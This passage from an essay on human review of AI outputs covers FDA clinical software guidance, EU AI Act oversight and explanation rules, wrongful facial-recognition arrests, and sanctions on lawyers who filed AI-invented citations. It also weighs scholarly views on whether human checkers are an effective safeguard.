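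In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) question whether the FDA put innovation ahead of patient safety. They think the agency was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if developers haven't validated them properly. They also note that the agency made these changes without seeking public comment. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue that safety research must now keep up with the use of clinical AI.

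Covington considers the change modest and the old approach hard to defend. The 2022 version seemed to require a list of options even where only one was medically appropriate, and critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that some of its limits had no basis in the statute. Another argument concerns access to care. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) points out that over 40 million rural residents live where primary care is scarce, and that clinical AI could give small clinics there support they otherwise lack.

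The old rule on lists probably did little for independent review. If a tool adds two treatments that no competent doctor would choose to the one it favors, the doctor learns nothing about whether the favored one is right. The handling of risk scores is a greater concern. A doctor can compare a recommended antibiotic with a guideline, but can't look up whether a patient's risk of heart trouble is 12%. The doctor can check the inputs and the score's past accuracy, but that doesn't verify the inference itself.

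The guidance mentions AI only as one example of a method, and Covington notes that it doesn't settle how products such as chatbots for clinicians could meet the conditions. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency proposes to rate risk by how strongly a tool directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. The discussion paper does not set policy, and it leaves open which generative tools count as devices.

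### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. Three of its articles are relevant to verification.

Article 13 requires the developer to make a system transparent enough for the organization using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Unlike the FDA's fourth condition, Article 13 doesn't specifically require the developer to let a reviewer examine the basis for each recommendation.

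Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness may not be enough, since a reviewer who knows about the bias can still lack evidence they need, such as a missing page of a lease.

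The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match may do the most harm.

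How much a second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, 4% get past both. But suppose one false match in ten is such a close look-alike that each person accepts it 80% of the time, and each accepts about 13% of the others. Each still confirms 20% overall, but now

0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.133² ≈ 8%

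get past both. Software that searches millions of faces for the closest resemblance is likely to produce exactly these look-alikes.

Article 86 lets a person whom a decision seriously affects ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and the AI's role in it. This right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, unless other EU law already provides it. A rejected job applicant could learn that a score had counted against her and correct an employment date used to calculate it, even if nobody could explain how the model weighed that date.

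Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties. For the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification, Articles 13 and 14 now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before those rules apply.

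### Facial recognition and the witness who adds nothing

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Facial recognition software had compared a poor image from the shop's security video with a database of photographs and listed his old driver's license photo as a possible match. Detectives put the photo in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had watched the same video but hadn't seen the theft itself. The contractor picked out Williams. He was innocent, and police held him for about 30 hours.

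The police had a match and a witness, but both came from the same video, and the witness recognized a face the software had already chosen. Even someone who saw the crime adds little by recognizing such a face. The software searches for people who resemble the culprit, so an innocent person it selects is likely to look familiar.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker a lineup identification is as evidence when police found the suspect because he looks like the culprit. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the person the software picked is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty person from a lineup 60% of the time. The witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found him through a fingerprint, but 50% of the time if they found him because of his resemblance to the culprit. The identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 in the first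 case and by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 in the second. The probability of guilt would rise from 30% to 72% in the first case, but only to 34% in the second.

In June 2024, Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit by paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules on facial recognition. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a lineup. Before holding a lineup, they need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 prohibits arrests based on a match unless independently obtained evidence supports it.

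Other police forces have continued to make the same mistake. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that 15 departments had arrested people based on software matches, without independent evidence. That April, New York police arrested a man after software matched him and the victim picked his photo from a lineup. He was about eight inches taller than the person she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. In a case that became public in 2026, a woman from Tennessee spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota. A detective had compared her photographs with the suspect's image and thought they matched. Bank records later showed she had been in Tennessee.

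Height, phone data and bank records are useful here because they don't depend on what the person's face looks like. Police could have checked them before making an arrest.

### Lawyers who sign what an AI wrote

Lawyers have long been responsible for what they file in court, whoever drafted it. In 2024, the American Bar Association applied this to AI in Formal Opinion 512, which says that lawyers must understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, and that how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. In 2026, New York's courts adopted a policy that includes a model rule judges can choose to adopt. Under that rule, anyone who uses AI in a filing, including people without a lawyer, must carefully review the document and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases or other invented material.

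In *From Process to Evidence*, a July study of New York's rules, Williams (2026) argues that lawyers can't meet these duties properly because nobody has given them the evidence they need. To decide how much to check, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. These correspond to p, L and d in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. According to Williams, existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at particular times. Courts and bar associations have relied instead on training, checklists and approvals. When New York's courts approve a tool for their own staff, for example, the approval covers its technological safety but not its suitability for any particular legal task.

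Williams also distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A lawyer can look up an invented case and find that it doesn't exist, but nothing in a brief points to a binding decision that the AI overlooked. Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't catch omissions, even in principle, and that finding them requires redoing the work. That may be too pessimistic, because a lawyer can search separately for later or contrary decisions without rewriting the brief, just as the property manager can search the lease for "notice". New York City's bar association similarly advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research.

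Sanctions have mostly been for errors that were easy to check. The database that Williams cites lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI-invented material in legal cases. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court refused to award money to the opposing side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either. In another California case that year, a court-appointed official was persuaded by the authorities cited in a brief until he looked them up and found that some didn't exist. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. In March 2026, a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen false or misrepresented citations.

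A fine gives lawyers a reason to open each cited case, which takes minutes. It may do less to make them look for relevant decisions that are missing, because a court can't penalize anyone for omitting a decision if it doesn't know about the decision either.

### What should the reviewer's job be?

Behind these rules is a disagreement about whether a person who checks an opaque model's outputs is a good safeguard at all.

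Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, would move much of the burden from the individual reviewer to institutions. They argue that how a model works and whether an organization should use it are separate questions. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to remove a surgeon's license, without needing a theory of her brain. For AI, Konrad and colleagues propose "calibrated verification", which authorizes one specific use at a time based on six properties: a defined domain, outputs that others can check, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each property scores 1 if it is present and documented and 0 if it isn't, and the lowest score is the overall score. A police system with everything except a way for suspects to challenge a match would score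 0, although its average would be 5/6.

Their best argument for authorizing uses instead of models is that AI's abilities are uneven. In an experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who didn't. Monitoring is also lacking. A review they cite found that only 9.0% of the documents for FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective study of performance after release.

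Organizations may treat the six properties as paperwork. A hospital could document a monitoring plan that rarely finds errors and still score 1. Williams criticizes courts for substituting process for evidence in this way. Even a well-run scheme can't show a doctor whether the model is wrong about a particular patient.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares opaque AI to human experts. People evacuate their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane. Deferring in this way is reasonable, and often responsible, because most people couldn't judge the meteorologists' reasoning even if they saw it. Ross argues that transparency is mainly a means of establishing trust, so opaque AI may be acceptable if people can establish its trustworthiness another way. Insisting on full understanding would exclude AI from high-stakes areas where it could help most. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback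 on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA is considering a related approach, inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials, in which it would evaluate generative AI devices partly by their competence.

The comparison is weaker when the reviewer is also an expert. A patient may have to defer to a radiologist, but another radiologist can examine the scan, and the fourth condition in the FDA's rule assumes that a professional will use that ability. Courts also let lawyers question an expert witness about the basis for an opinion, and the other side can call its own expert. A second copy of the same model would be much less independent than a second expert. Ross accepts that opaque AI may be unsuitable for some decisions, such as hiring, where a model could discriminate through a combination of seemingly neutral facts without anyone noticing.

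The third position is that organizations should avoid putting people in the checking role. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that an accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to accurate decisions, because people may ignore it when it is right or stop paying attention. In one study Buijsman cites, people judged hotel reviews correctly 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with a model that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the model. In another study, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those given a model that was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those given one that was 75% accurate.

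Buijsman would still allow opaque AI to support important decisions if a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. A detective who gets a name from facial recognition can meet this standard by finding the stolen watches in the suspect's home, but not by asking a witness to confirm the software's choice.

This approach could have serious drawbacks where models are much better than people. Buijsman discusses the philosopher Alex London's objection that favoring explanations over accuracy can harm patients whose diseases go undetected. Checking is also sometimes a good use of people's time. Opening a cited case or tracing a path through a maze is quick and reliable, and banning such checks would remove an effective safeguard. The argument for a ban is stronger in tasks such as ranking job candidates, where the checker has no decisive evidence to look at.

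Someone must answer for the errors a reviewer misses, whatever the reviewer's role. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health providers are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. That is convincing when no clinician could have seen the defect, but less so when the developer supplied the study, marked the relevant passage and left enough time to read it, and the doctor didn't look.
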